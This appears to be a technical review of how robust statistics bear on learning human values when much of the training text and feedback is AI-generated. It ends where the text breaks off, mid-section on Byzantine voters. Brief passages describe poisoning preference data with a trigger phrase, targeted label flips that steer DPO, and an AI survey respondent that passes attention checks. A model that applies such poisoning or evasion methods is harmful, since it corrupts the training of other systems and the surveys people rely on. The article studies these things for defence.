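# Learning Human Values from Text That Is Mostly Synthetic

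## Value learning, contaminated data and the breakdown point

Value learning means inferring what people want or approve of from their text, choices and ratings. Developers of large language models rely on it because an explicit formula for good behaviour has proved hard to write and examples of human judgment are plentiful. The inference depends on the assumption that people produced the examples. That assumption is becoming less accurate because language models now write some of the text and make some of the judgments used to train newer models.

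Statisticians have studied a general version of this problem since the 1960s, in a field called robust statistics. They study how an estimator, a rule that turns data into an estimate, behaves when some of the data does not come from the distribution one wants to learn. Such data counts as contamination whether or not anyone intended harm. The field's best-known result is that no general-purpose estimator is guaranteed to be accurate if more than half of the data may be arbitrary. This result depends on the contamination being arbitrary, and it is far from obvious that text written by language models fits that description.

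Throughout, h is the fraction of a dataset that people produced (the human share), and 1 − h is the fraction that AI models produced (the synthetic share).

### How values reach a model

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Nobody marks any of the text as good or bad at this stage. The text is full of opinions, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce them to some degree.

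Explicit judgments come in afterwards, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons to score outputs by how much people would prefer them, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* An AI judge can also make the comparisons, and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) lists both human and AI feedback as standard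 parts of training.

To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 instead of 1 would make it 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap. The model cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when real comparisons break the model's assumptions, the fitting procedure still returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data. So a developer who pools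 comparisons from people and from AI judges with different tastes will get a single set of scores, with no warning that it describes neither group.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones, relative to a fixed reference model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) set out to defend DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*.

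This later training seems to overwrite only part of what the pretraining text taught. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models that developers had built on two families of pretrained models, Llama and Gemma, using the score each gave to every item in the vocabulary as a reply to a prompt. The values reflected in the scores differed systematically between the two families. The same differences appeared in the pretrained models' word probabilities and in new reward models that the researchers trained from different pretrained models while controlling for the source and quantity of preference data. Pretraining text therefore influences a reward model's values separately from the preference comparisons, and cleaning up the comparisons would not remove that influence.

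*Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers, the stage between pretraining and preference training, set the model's values. Later training on widely used preference datasets barely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express much the same values. Synthetic pairs with a deliberately wide gap in values did change them. The number of synthetic comparisons is therefore a poor guide to their influence, which depends on how the paired answers differ.

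In the remaining channel, people rate a statement or answer a survey, and the learner summarises the numbers, perhaps by taking the mean or the median. Little language-model training works quite this way, but the effect of contamination on an estimate is easiest to see here.

### Ten scores and the breakdown point

Suppose ten people give a proposal scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The mean and the median are both 4.5, since the median of an even number of scores is halfway between the two middle ones. Now suppose someone replaces scores with 1,000, starting from the highest.

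| Scores replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 103.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 402.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 501.6 | 502 |
| 6 | 601.2 | 1,000 |

One bad score ruins the mean, and a number larger than 1,000 would distort it further, without limit. The median stays put until the fifth replacement, when the two middle scores are a human 4 and a fake 1,000. After the sixth, both middle scores are fake and the median no longer depends on what any person said. Defining the median as the lower middle score would not protect it against five replacements, because the intruder could write −1,000 instead.

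The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of arbitrary data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For ten scores, it is 1/10 for the mean and 5/10 for the median. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber introduced the version that counts replacements in a finite sample in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the upper bound for n scores as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, which is also 5/10 for ten scores. Some authors instead count the most replacements that an estimator can tolerate. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) uses this convention, under which the breakdown point for ten scores is 4/10 for the median and zero for the mean.

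The ceiling holds only for estimators that move with the data, so that adding 3 to every score adds 3 to the estimate. No estimator in that class can have a higher breakdown point than the median, roughly because once half the scores have moved together, we can't tell which half stayed where it was. Outside that class, Davies and Gather note that knowing the range of possible values in advance can raise the breakdown point to 1.

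That case matters for surveys, which usually have a fixed scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, no estimate can go to infinity, so none can break down in the formal sense. But replacing the five lowest of the ten scores with 7s still raises the median to 7. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical notion "very pessimistic" because it describes only the worst case. They propose a version for finite shifts, based on the smallest fraction of the data that someone must change to move the estimate by a chosen amount. By their definition, moving the median of the ten scores by one point takes two replacements, and moving it by two points takes four. The mean requires the same numbers of replacements. The median is usually more robust because it is less sensitive to extreme values, but a fixed scale already excludes those.

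### Four models of contamination

The definition of a breakdown point rests on the assumption that the bad data can be anything. Other results assume more limited corruption, and whether a guarantee exists at a given h depends heavily on the assumption.

The mildest-looking assumption is a mixture. Each data point comes from the human distribution X with probability h, and otherwise from some other distribution N, so that the learner draws from

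P = h·X + (1 − h)·N

The model comes from *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992; first published in 1964), which treats normal distributions with this kind of contamination. N can be arbitrary, but it only adds to the human data. This describes reasonably well how AI-written pages accumulate on the web beside human ones.

Adversarial replacement is harsher. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a definition in which an adversary inspects the sample, then replaces up to a fixed fraction of it with arbitrary points. The choice of which points to remove matters a great deal. Four fake scores of 1,000 leave the median of the ten scores unchanged if they replace the four highest, but raise it by two points if they replace the four lowest. In a collection of opinions, the adversary could remove exactly those that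 disagree with its own.

Keeping a dataset secret gives little protection against corruption, because an adversary who sees the sample has little advantage over one who doesn't. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare adaptive adversaries, who see the sample before corrupting it, with oblivious ones, who must commit to their corruptions beforehand. They show that an algorithm that works against oblivious adversaries also works against adaptive ones if it first collects a polynomially larger sample and then runs on a random part of it.

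Results on oblivious errors, the third model, can seem to contradict this because "oblivious" is used in two senses. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) studies linear regression, where each observation is a prediction from known features plus an error. Someone fixes all the errors, however large, before the features are drawn at random. Under that assumption, the estimate converges on the truth even as the share of corrupted observations approaches 1, whereas against an adversary who adapts to the data, a unique answer requires that share to stay below one half. (The paper's α, the clean fraction, corresponds to h.) The adversary in Blanc and Valiant also commits in advance, but may commit to a rule such as "reverse every answer about taxation", which ties the errors to the questions. The errors in the regression model don't depend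 on the features, so they are closer to those of a faulty form that garbles answers regardless of what it asked.

Random label flips apply to comparisons. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that each recorded preference is the reverse of the true one with probability ε, where ε is below one half. If people truly prefer A with probability p, the data will show A winning with probability

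(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)

Flipping one label in five for the earlier pair, with p = 0.73, reduces A's win rate to about 64%, and a Bradley–Terry fit then puts the gap in scores at 0.57 instead of 1. The order is still correct. The information disappears completely only at ε = 0.5.

The flip rate ε and the synthetic share are different quantities. If AI judges made 80% of the comparisons and chose at random, half of their choices would agree with people by chance. ε would then be 0.4, and the human ordering could still be recovered at h = 0.2.

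### Three kinds of synthetic text

Which of these models fits depends on the synthetic text, which comes in at least three kinds with very different consequences.

Some synthetic text may imitate human views faithfully. In that case N equals X in the mixture formula, so P equals X whatever the value of h. Such text is not contamination by the definition above, so the synthetic share is only an upper limit on the contamination that AI models contribute. However, copies carry no new information about people, so a confidence interval that treats a thousand imitations of one survey as a thousand new respondents will be far too narrow.

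Other text leans consistently in one direction. If synthetic scores run higher than human scores by an amount b on average, the mean of the pooled data is too high by (1 − h)·b. With b = 0.5 and h = 0.2 the error is 0.4, and collecting more of the same data will not reduce it. The error changes steadily with h, with no jump at one half. With comparisons, crossing one half can matter, but only if human and AI judges disagree about the order. If the gap between answers A and B is 1 for human judges and −1 for AI judges, then at h = 0.4 answer A wins just 45% of the time, and the fitted order is the reverse of the human one. If the AI judges also prefer A, but more weakly, no synthetic share can reverse the order.

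There are reasons to expect this kind of lean in language models. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after training on human feedback, though the cause is unclear. They also warn that knowledge workers increasingly hand their tasks to chatbots, which would introduce the same lean to data that developers record as human. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* reviews research that finds a general loss of linguistic and conceptual diversity in models after preference training. This loss is a different distortion from a shift in the average, because text could match the average human view exactly and still leave out most of the people who hold a different view.

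Some people produce text to mislead. Casper and colleagues suggest that an annotator might favour harmful answers whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, so that the model misbehaves when it sees the phrase, though they note that the feasibility of this is unclear. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who reverses a limited number of preference labels to steer DPO towards a chosen target. For the simplified class of models they analyse, reversing a label changes that pair's contribution to training by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two answers differ more in the features the model uses. The attacker can therefore work out in advance which labels to reverse. Random flips at the same rate would mostly fall on other pairs and would not push the model in a consistent direction.

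Because the breakdown point covers all of these cases with one number, it has to assume the worst of them. Loh calls it "a very rough notion" that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data. A synthetic share above one half therefore removes a guarantee that would hold against any data, but the estimate may still be excellent if the synthetic text is faithful, or only slightly off if the text is slightly biased. A share well below one half can also be unsafe. With h = 0.9, a single hostile score in ten moved the mean from 4.5 to 103.8.

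## Measurements of how much text and human feedback is synthetic

Web pages carry no reliable record of who wrote them, so estimates of h for the web depend on detectors, which are programs that judge from patterns in a text whether a language model helped write it. Recent estimates of the synthetic share range from 10% to 50%, mostly because researchers choose different pages to count, but also because detectors misclassify both human and synthetic text.

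### The crawlable web in August 2026

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models. Their 71 snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026. In each one, they sampled websites from six tiers of PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked sites link to a site, then reweighted the results to match the whole archive. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

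| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 23.6% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |

The synthetic share is well below one half in all of these groups. The most central tier consists of several hundred sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least central tier holds 90% of all sites, including those of hair salons, roofers and dog walkers. The difference in synthetic share between these two tiers hardly changes when the researchers give every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types. The two least central tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021, so much of the new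 synthetic text is probably small-business copy, which has little to do with human values.

The 24% in the first row can't be used directly as 1 − h. It includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised. An edited opinion column still carries its author's opinions, so 24% overstates how much human judgment is missing. But it is a share of pages, and the synthetic share is about twice as high among pages of 300 words or more (30%) as among pages under 150 words (15%), so the synthetic share of words is probably higher than 24%.

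A bigger problem for value learning is that the sample excludes most individual posts, comments and reviews, where people often say what they approve of. Visokay and colleagues count only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins or on sites that block it. The study provides no estimate of h for individual posts, comments and reviews.

### Correcting a flagged share

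A detector's raw count needs two corrections. Let f be the false-positive rate, the chance that the detector flags a page a person wrote, and let s be the sensitivity, the chance that it flags a page with AI text. If a fraction p of pages really contains AI text, the detector will flag a fraction

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For their main detector, the open-weight version of Pangram, Visokay and colleagues measured f = 0.045 on English pages from before 2022 and s = 0.725 on English benchmark texts. Suppose it flags 498 of 2,000 pages, or 24.9%. The formula gives p = (0.249 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.30, or 600 synthetic pages. The detector would have caught 435 of those, missed 165, and wrongly flagged 63 of the 1,400 human pages. At these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the detector flags about 14% of pages, so the raw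 count is too high below that point and too low above it.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of f and s. Including the benchmark texts that overlap with Pangram's training data would raise s to 0.899 and lower the estimate from the same 498 flags from 30% to 24%. The false-positive rate, f, also varies greatly between kinds of page. Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language. Applying the English-only rate of 4.5% to those pages would give an estimate that 35% contained AI text, when almost none did. Errors cluster within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger the detector. In other languages s is only 0.363, so each correctly flagged page represents nearly three pages that contain AI text.

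Visokay and colleagues therefore estimate false positives separately by language, length, domain type and centrality. They count every flagged page from before 2022 as a false positive. This assumption is well supported, since Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from that period, and the open version had flagged neither of them.

No one can run a comparable check for 2026, because nobody has a sample of current web pages known to be written by people. If the detector flags more pages, either AI text has become more common or the detector has started to make more mistakes on human text. The researchers assume that the error rates may have shifted once, after 2021. Across the 15 versions of their model that allow a single shift and a trend over time, the estimate ranges from 22.3% to 24.2%. With no shift, it is 27.7%, though that version fits the data much worse.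 In a small pilot where they let the false-positive rate drift from one snapshot to the next, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, and the researchers could not tell from the data which version was right.

The second detector, Binoculars, performed near chance on web pages, so the estimate in effect depends on Pangram alone. The credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is conditional on the single shift and greatly understates the overall uncertainty. Even so, h stays above 0.7 for every value from 9% to 28%.

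### Why other studies found 10%, 35% and 50%

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and open detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. They found signs of AI writing in 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, less than a third of the English-only figure above.

Detector error accounts for little of that gap. Pew did not correct its share for detector error, but its detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72.5% of AI text, the corrected share would be 12.6%. To reach 32.8%, it would have to miss more than 70% of AI text. The choice of pages explains more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues discard about 42% of the pages in Common Crawl because they hold too little main text, and strip menus and other boilerplate from the rest. They calculate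 that without those steps their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, although all of it is higher. Pew's cut-off was probably stricter in practice, since it produced fewer false positives, and a stricter cut-off also misses more AI text.

The 10% figure also combines old and new pages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35%. But according to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and those pages are not a random selection.

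Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found the same percentage in a different archive. They sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each through a commercial version of Pangram. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The match with Pew is partly luck, because Pew's 35% covers everything since late 2022, while this figure covers only the newest pages and dates from a year earlier.

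The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies rank in search results. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* classifies 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl with three commercial detectors and averages the results. The share that was mainly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It has stayed close to 50% since the first quarter of 2025; it was 50.9% at the end of that year and 49.9% in early 2026.

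| Study | What it counts | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | 10%, uncorrected |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | 24%, corrected |
| Pew Research Center | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | 35%, uncorrected |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | 35%, uncorrected |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50%, uncorrected |

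Only new English articles are at the limit, and it isn't clear which side of it they fall on. Graphite found that its detectors missed under 2% of AI articles on average, but it tested them on articles that three recent models had written from a summary, with no human editing. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the AI texts in a benchmark built mostly from models of 2023. If Graphite's detectors missed as large a share, the formula above would put the true share of AI articles near 57%. An error in the other direction is also likely, because some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* points out, and people presumably wrote most of what is on those sites.

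Whether the whole web will follow depends on why Visokay and colleagues found accelerating growth when Graphite found a plateau. If new pages stay half synthetic and gradually replace old ones, the synthetic share of the archive should rise more and more slowly towards 50% and never pass it, but the observed growth has sped up. Business sites and other pages outside Graphite's definition of an article may still be becoming more synthetic, or new pages may be replacing old ones faster. Some of the acceleration could also come from a rise in false positives. If the recent pace continued in a straight line, English-only pages would pass 50% in early 2028 and the whole archive in late 2029, but the plateau is a good reason to doubt that it will.

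Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites. The AI sites were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning. Both differences would bias an estimate of human attitudes by making people seem more cheerful and more alike than they are. However, the comparison doesn't control for the type of site. If businesses with something to sell are quicker to adopt AI, some of the cheerfulness comes from advertising rather than from AI. The study found no significant link between the spread of AI text and the rate of factual errors.

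### The forecast of 90%

All of these shares are far below the forecast, repeated in the press for years, that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. Axios and many other outlets attribute the forecast to Europol, the European Union's police agency. But Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?*, only cites unnamed experts' view that "as much as 90%" of online content "may" be synthetic by 2026, and its footnote cites Nina Schick's 2020 book, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*.

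The title of Maggie Harrison's *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026* made the forecast sound more certain by replacing "may" with "will" and dropping "as much as". In May 2024 the Norwegian fact-checkers at Faktisk.no rated the claim that Europol had made such an estimate "not verifiable", according to their entry in CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks.

Schick's book came out two years before ChatGPT. Europol's definition of synthetic media covers anything AI has generated or manipulated, including images and video, so measurements of text can't refute a forecast about all media. But 90% was far too high for text on the open web.

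### Annotators and survey respondents

Dolezal and colleagues expect the later stages of training to be mostly unaffected, because developers mostly create new data for those stages instead of taking it from the web. But new data can also be synthetic, since an annotator may use a chatbot to do the work without saying so, or a developer may replace the annotators with a model.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier to look for signs of AI, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues put the rate at around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model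 and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

These rates are for writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort, and they don't carry over directly to preference data. A worker who only has to click on the better of two answers has less to gain from using a chatbot, but a click also leaves no prose for a detector to examine. Without a flagged share, the correction formula can't be applied, so estimating h for comparisons requires trusting whoever collected them.

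The same goes for multiple-choice surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that keeps a consistent persona and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The polls were so close that, in a poll of 1,000 people, the predicted winner could have changed even if about 95% of the responses were human.

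Westwood's experiment shows what such a respondent can do but does not measure how many are already answering surveys. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that Courtney Kennedy, who is responsible for methods at Pew, counts AI-generated responses and fake participants among the growing threats to polling but still considers rigorous methods reliable. Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, a practice known as silicon sampling.

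### Preference datasets

Developers usually document when they use a model as the judge, so h is known by design for some datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes comparisons made by crowd workers, about 170,000 of which the company released. For these judgments, h is 1 if the workers did their own judging. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, so h is 0. Models wrote the answers in both datasets. This matters less than who judged them, although people can only express a preference between the options they see.

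A third dataset, from *Constitutional AI* (2022), was already more than half synthetic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and 183,000 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so the human share was h = 0.42. An AI model made all the comparisons about harm, which are the ones closest to ethics, by following principles that the researchers had written.

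Developers often combine datasets, and h then depends on how they count comparisons. Suppose someone merges Anthropic's 170,000 human comparisons with UltraFeedback. Taking one pair of answers from each UltraFeedback prompt adds 64,000 AI comparisons, and h is 0.73. But each prompt has four answers, which make six pairs. Using all six, and ignoring ties, adds 384,000 comparisons from the same judgments and lowers h to 0.31.

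## Proofs that set the limit at one half, and how estimators fail near it

The proof of the one-half limit is short, and it makes clear which kinds of synthetic text the limit applies to.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a learner sees six scores: 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 101.3, 101.5 and 101.8. People wrote one group of three and a language model wrote the other, but the learner doesn't know which is which. If people wrote the low scores, the right answer is about 1.5, and if they wrote the high scores, it is about 101.5. The data are the same in both cases, so any rule returns the same number and must be off by at least 50 in one of them. Moving the clusters further apart increases that error without limit. More data wouldn't help, because six million scores could fall into the same two clusters.

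When h is above one half, the larger of two distant clusters must be the human one, and the confusion disappears. Below one half it gets worse. At h = 0.2, a model can write four fake clusters to go with the real one, and the learner faces five possible worlds. (A learner that may return five answers can still include the right one, which is the idea behind list-decodable learning.)

This argument limits how accurate an estimate can be. The breakdown point is slightly different because it depends on how far an estimate moves from its value on the clean data, whether or not that value was right. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, mention a rule that returns a life expectancy of 75 for every dataset, much as German insurers must use figures specified by law. Because this estimate never moves, its breakdown point is 1 under the usual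 definition, even though the rule ignores the data.

To exclude such rules, the theorem covers only equivariant estimators, the ones that move with the data. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a proof for samples of any size. For six scores it goes like this:

1. Start with the clean scores 1.3, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.8.
2. Add 100 to one copy of each. Call the result the upper sample.
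3. Subtract 100 from every score in the upper sample. The three altered scores return to their original places, and the other three now lie 100 below theirs. Call this the lower sample.
4. Each of these samples differs from the clean one in only three scores.
5. An equivariant estimator must give the lower sample an estimate exactly 100 below that of the upper sample. The two estimates can't both be within 50 of the clean one, so at least one of them has moved by 50 or more.
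6. Any number can take the place of 100, so three replacements out of six can move the estimate without limit.

The general version gives the upper bound for n scores. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Rousseeuw credits this bound to Donoho's 1982 work.

The proof depends on the altered scores being exact copies of the ones left behind. Davies and Gather point out that if one of the high scores is 101.51 instead of 101.5, it is easy to define an equivariant estimator that survives, although the median still fails. They also describe a case that may look less artificial. If the signal is a small set of points very close to a straight line and everything else is random noise, an equivariant method may well find the line even when 99% of the data is noise.

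So the limit of one half applies to synthetic data that could pass for the human data. If the model leaves a recognisable pattern and the learner knows it, the learner can tell the worlds apart. A trusted sample of human data would also make this possible.

### What a bounded scale changes

The theorem doesn't apply to opinion scales, because equivariance makes little sense on a scale from 1 to 7, where adding 3 to a 6 gives a number off the scale. For yes-or-no answers, the natural symmetry is swapping yes and no, and Davies and Gather cite a 2001 result by Ruckstuhl and Welsh that estimators with this symmetry can have a breakdown point of 1.

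Both worlds remain possible, however. If half of the answers are 1 and half are 7, the human average may be either 1 or 7. The most cautious estimate is 4, which is off by 3 in either case, and the learner could have given it without any data.

The guarantee improves gradually as the human share h grows. The synthetic answers may average anything from 1 to 7, so when h is at least one half, the possible human averages span a range up to 6(1 − h)/h wide. A learner that answers with the middle of that range is wrong by at most 3(1 − h)/h, which is 3 at h = 0.5, 1 at h = 0.75 and 0.33 at h = 0.9.

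A yes-or-no poll works the same way. Suppose 52% of all answers are yes and 24% are synthetic. If every synthetic answer is a yes, only 28 of every 76 people said yes, or 37%. If every synthetic answer is a no, 52 of every 76 people said yes, or 68%. We therefore can't tell from the poll which answer most people gave.

### How far estimators move before they break

The two-world argument also gives a limit on accuracy when people wrote most of the data. Distant clusters no longer cause confusion, but overlapping ones do. Suppose human scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre, which is −b in world A and +b in world B. The pooled data must contain at least h times the human curve in either world. The lowest curve that lies above both has an area of 2hΦ(b), where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal population below b. If that area is at most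 1, synthetic data can fill in whatever is missing and make the worlds look identical. Setting it equal to 1 gives

b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2h))

No rule can guarantee an error smaller than this b, because its answer must be off by at least b in one of the worlds.

The median achieves exactly this guarantee. Synthetic data biases the median most when it all lies on one side, say far to the right. Half of all the data then lies to the left of the median m, and all of that half is human, so hΦ(m) = 1/2 and m equals b. *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location* (Martin and Zamar, 1993) recounts Huber's 1964 proof that no equivariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias on normal data. *CRIMED* (2023), a paper on making decisions with corrupted rewards, repeats the result for any symmetric distribution with a single peak.

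The table compares the median with other estimators for standard normal human scores in a very large sample. Bias is in standard deviations.

| Estimator | Contamination at which it breaks down | Worst bias at 10% | At 25% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Any | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Trimmed mean (25% off each end) | Just above 25% | 0.15 | 0.55 | Unbounded |
| Median | 50% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
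| Huber loss | 50% | 0.18 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Fullest window (1 either side) | 41% | 0.71 | 1.36 | 3.14 |
| Mode | Any | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It does nearly as well as the median until contamination exceeds one quarter, the share it discards from each end, and then it fails completely.

The Huber loss grows with the square of the distance for nearby scores and linearly for distant ones, so a remote score pulls on the estimate no harder than a moderately distant one. The figures assume that the switch from quadratic to linear growth comes at 1.345 standard deviations and that the learner knows the standard deviation. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that symmetric losses whose pull levels off in this way have a breakdown point of one half. Losses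 that stop growing, and so ignore distant points, typically have a slightly lower breakdown point.

The window estimator is a simple example of a loss that ignores distant points. It finds the interval of a fixed width that contains the most scores and returns its centre. If 10% of the scores were 100, the mean would move by 10 and the median by 0.14, but the window estimate would not move. The worst contamination for this estimator is a tight cluster near the edge of the human scores. A window that covers the cluster and some of the human scores can then contain the most scores, which shifts the estimate toward the cluster.

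The fake cluster can also determine the estimate by itself. A window that reaches one standard deviation to either side holds only 68% of the human scores, so a sufficiently tight fake cluster needs to outnumber only those. If the window reaches just a tenth of a standard deviation, the breakdown point falls to 7%. The mode is the limiting case, in which any group of identical fake scores determines the estimate if the human scores are spread smoothly. This weakness matters for synthetic text. Dolezal and colleagues found that sites with AI text resemble one another more than other sites do.

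The median is less precise than the mean on clean normal data. Martin and Zamar put its efficiency there at 2/π, so the median of 1,000 scores is about as precise as the mean of 637. They looked for estimators that limit the worst-case bias without losing so much precision.

The median's worst bias rises slowly as contamination approaches one half, from 2.06 at 49% to 2.88 at 49.9%. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a matching bound, in which the squared error grows at most in proportion to log(1/(2h − 1)). At one half, the median fails abruptly. Davies and Gather imagine 20 scores from a standard normal distribution and move them one at a time about 200 units to the right. After nine moves the median is still close to zero, and the tenth takes it to about 100.

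None of these biases shrinks as the sample grows. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) shows that the smallest achievable bias is proportional to √(1 − h) if the human scores have only a finite variance, to (1 − h)√log(1/(1 − h)) if their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and to 1 − h if they are exactly normal. At 1% contamination, these expressions equal about 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01. The trimmed mean is optimal in the second case, so it is a sensible choice for a developer who is confident that contamination is low.

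Errors accumulate when values cover many questions. Taking the median of each question separately keeps the breakdown point at one half, but with 100 independent questions and 10% contamination, each median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations, which can put the combined estimate 1.4 standard deviations from the true centre. Tukey's median avoids this accumulation by looking for a point with plenty of data on both sides of every straight cut through it. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) cites Chen and Tyler's formula for the worst bias of Tukey's median in two or more dimensions, Φ⁻¹((2 − h)/(2h)), where h is the uncontaminated share of the data. This bias is only 0.28 at 10% contamination, however many questions there are, but it rises to 0.97 at 25% and becomes infinite at one third.

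These figures all describe the worst possible contamination. Suppose instead that 95% of the data is synthetic but closely follows the human distribution, except that its average is half a standard deviation too high. The mean then moves by 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 standard deviations, and the median moves by almost exactly the same amount. That is about half the error that 40% hostile data can cause in the median. A developer who knows only that h is 0.05 for one dataset and 0.6 for the other therefore can't tell which is better.

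### Preference comparisons with dishonest voters

The limit of one half also applies to the comparisons that reward models learn from, even though no single answer can be extreme. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies voters who compare pairs of items. Honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The others are "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for participants who may behave in any way. These Byzantine voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and they can coordinate.

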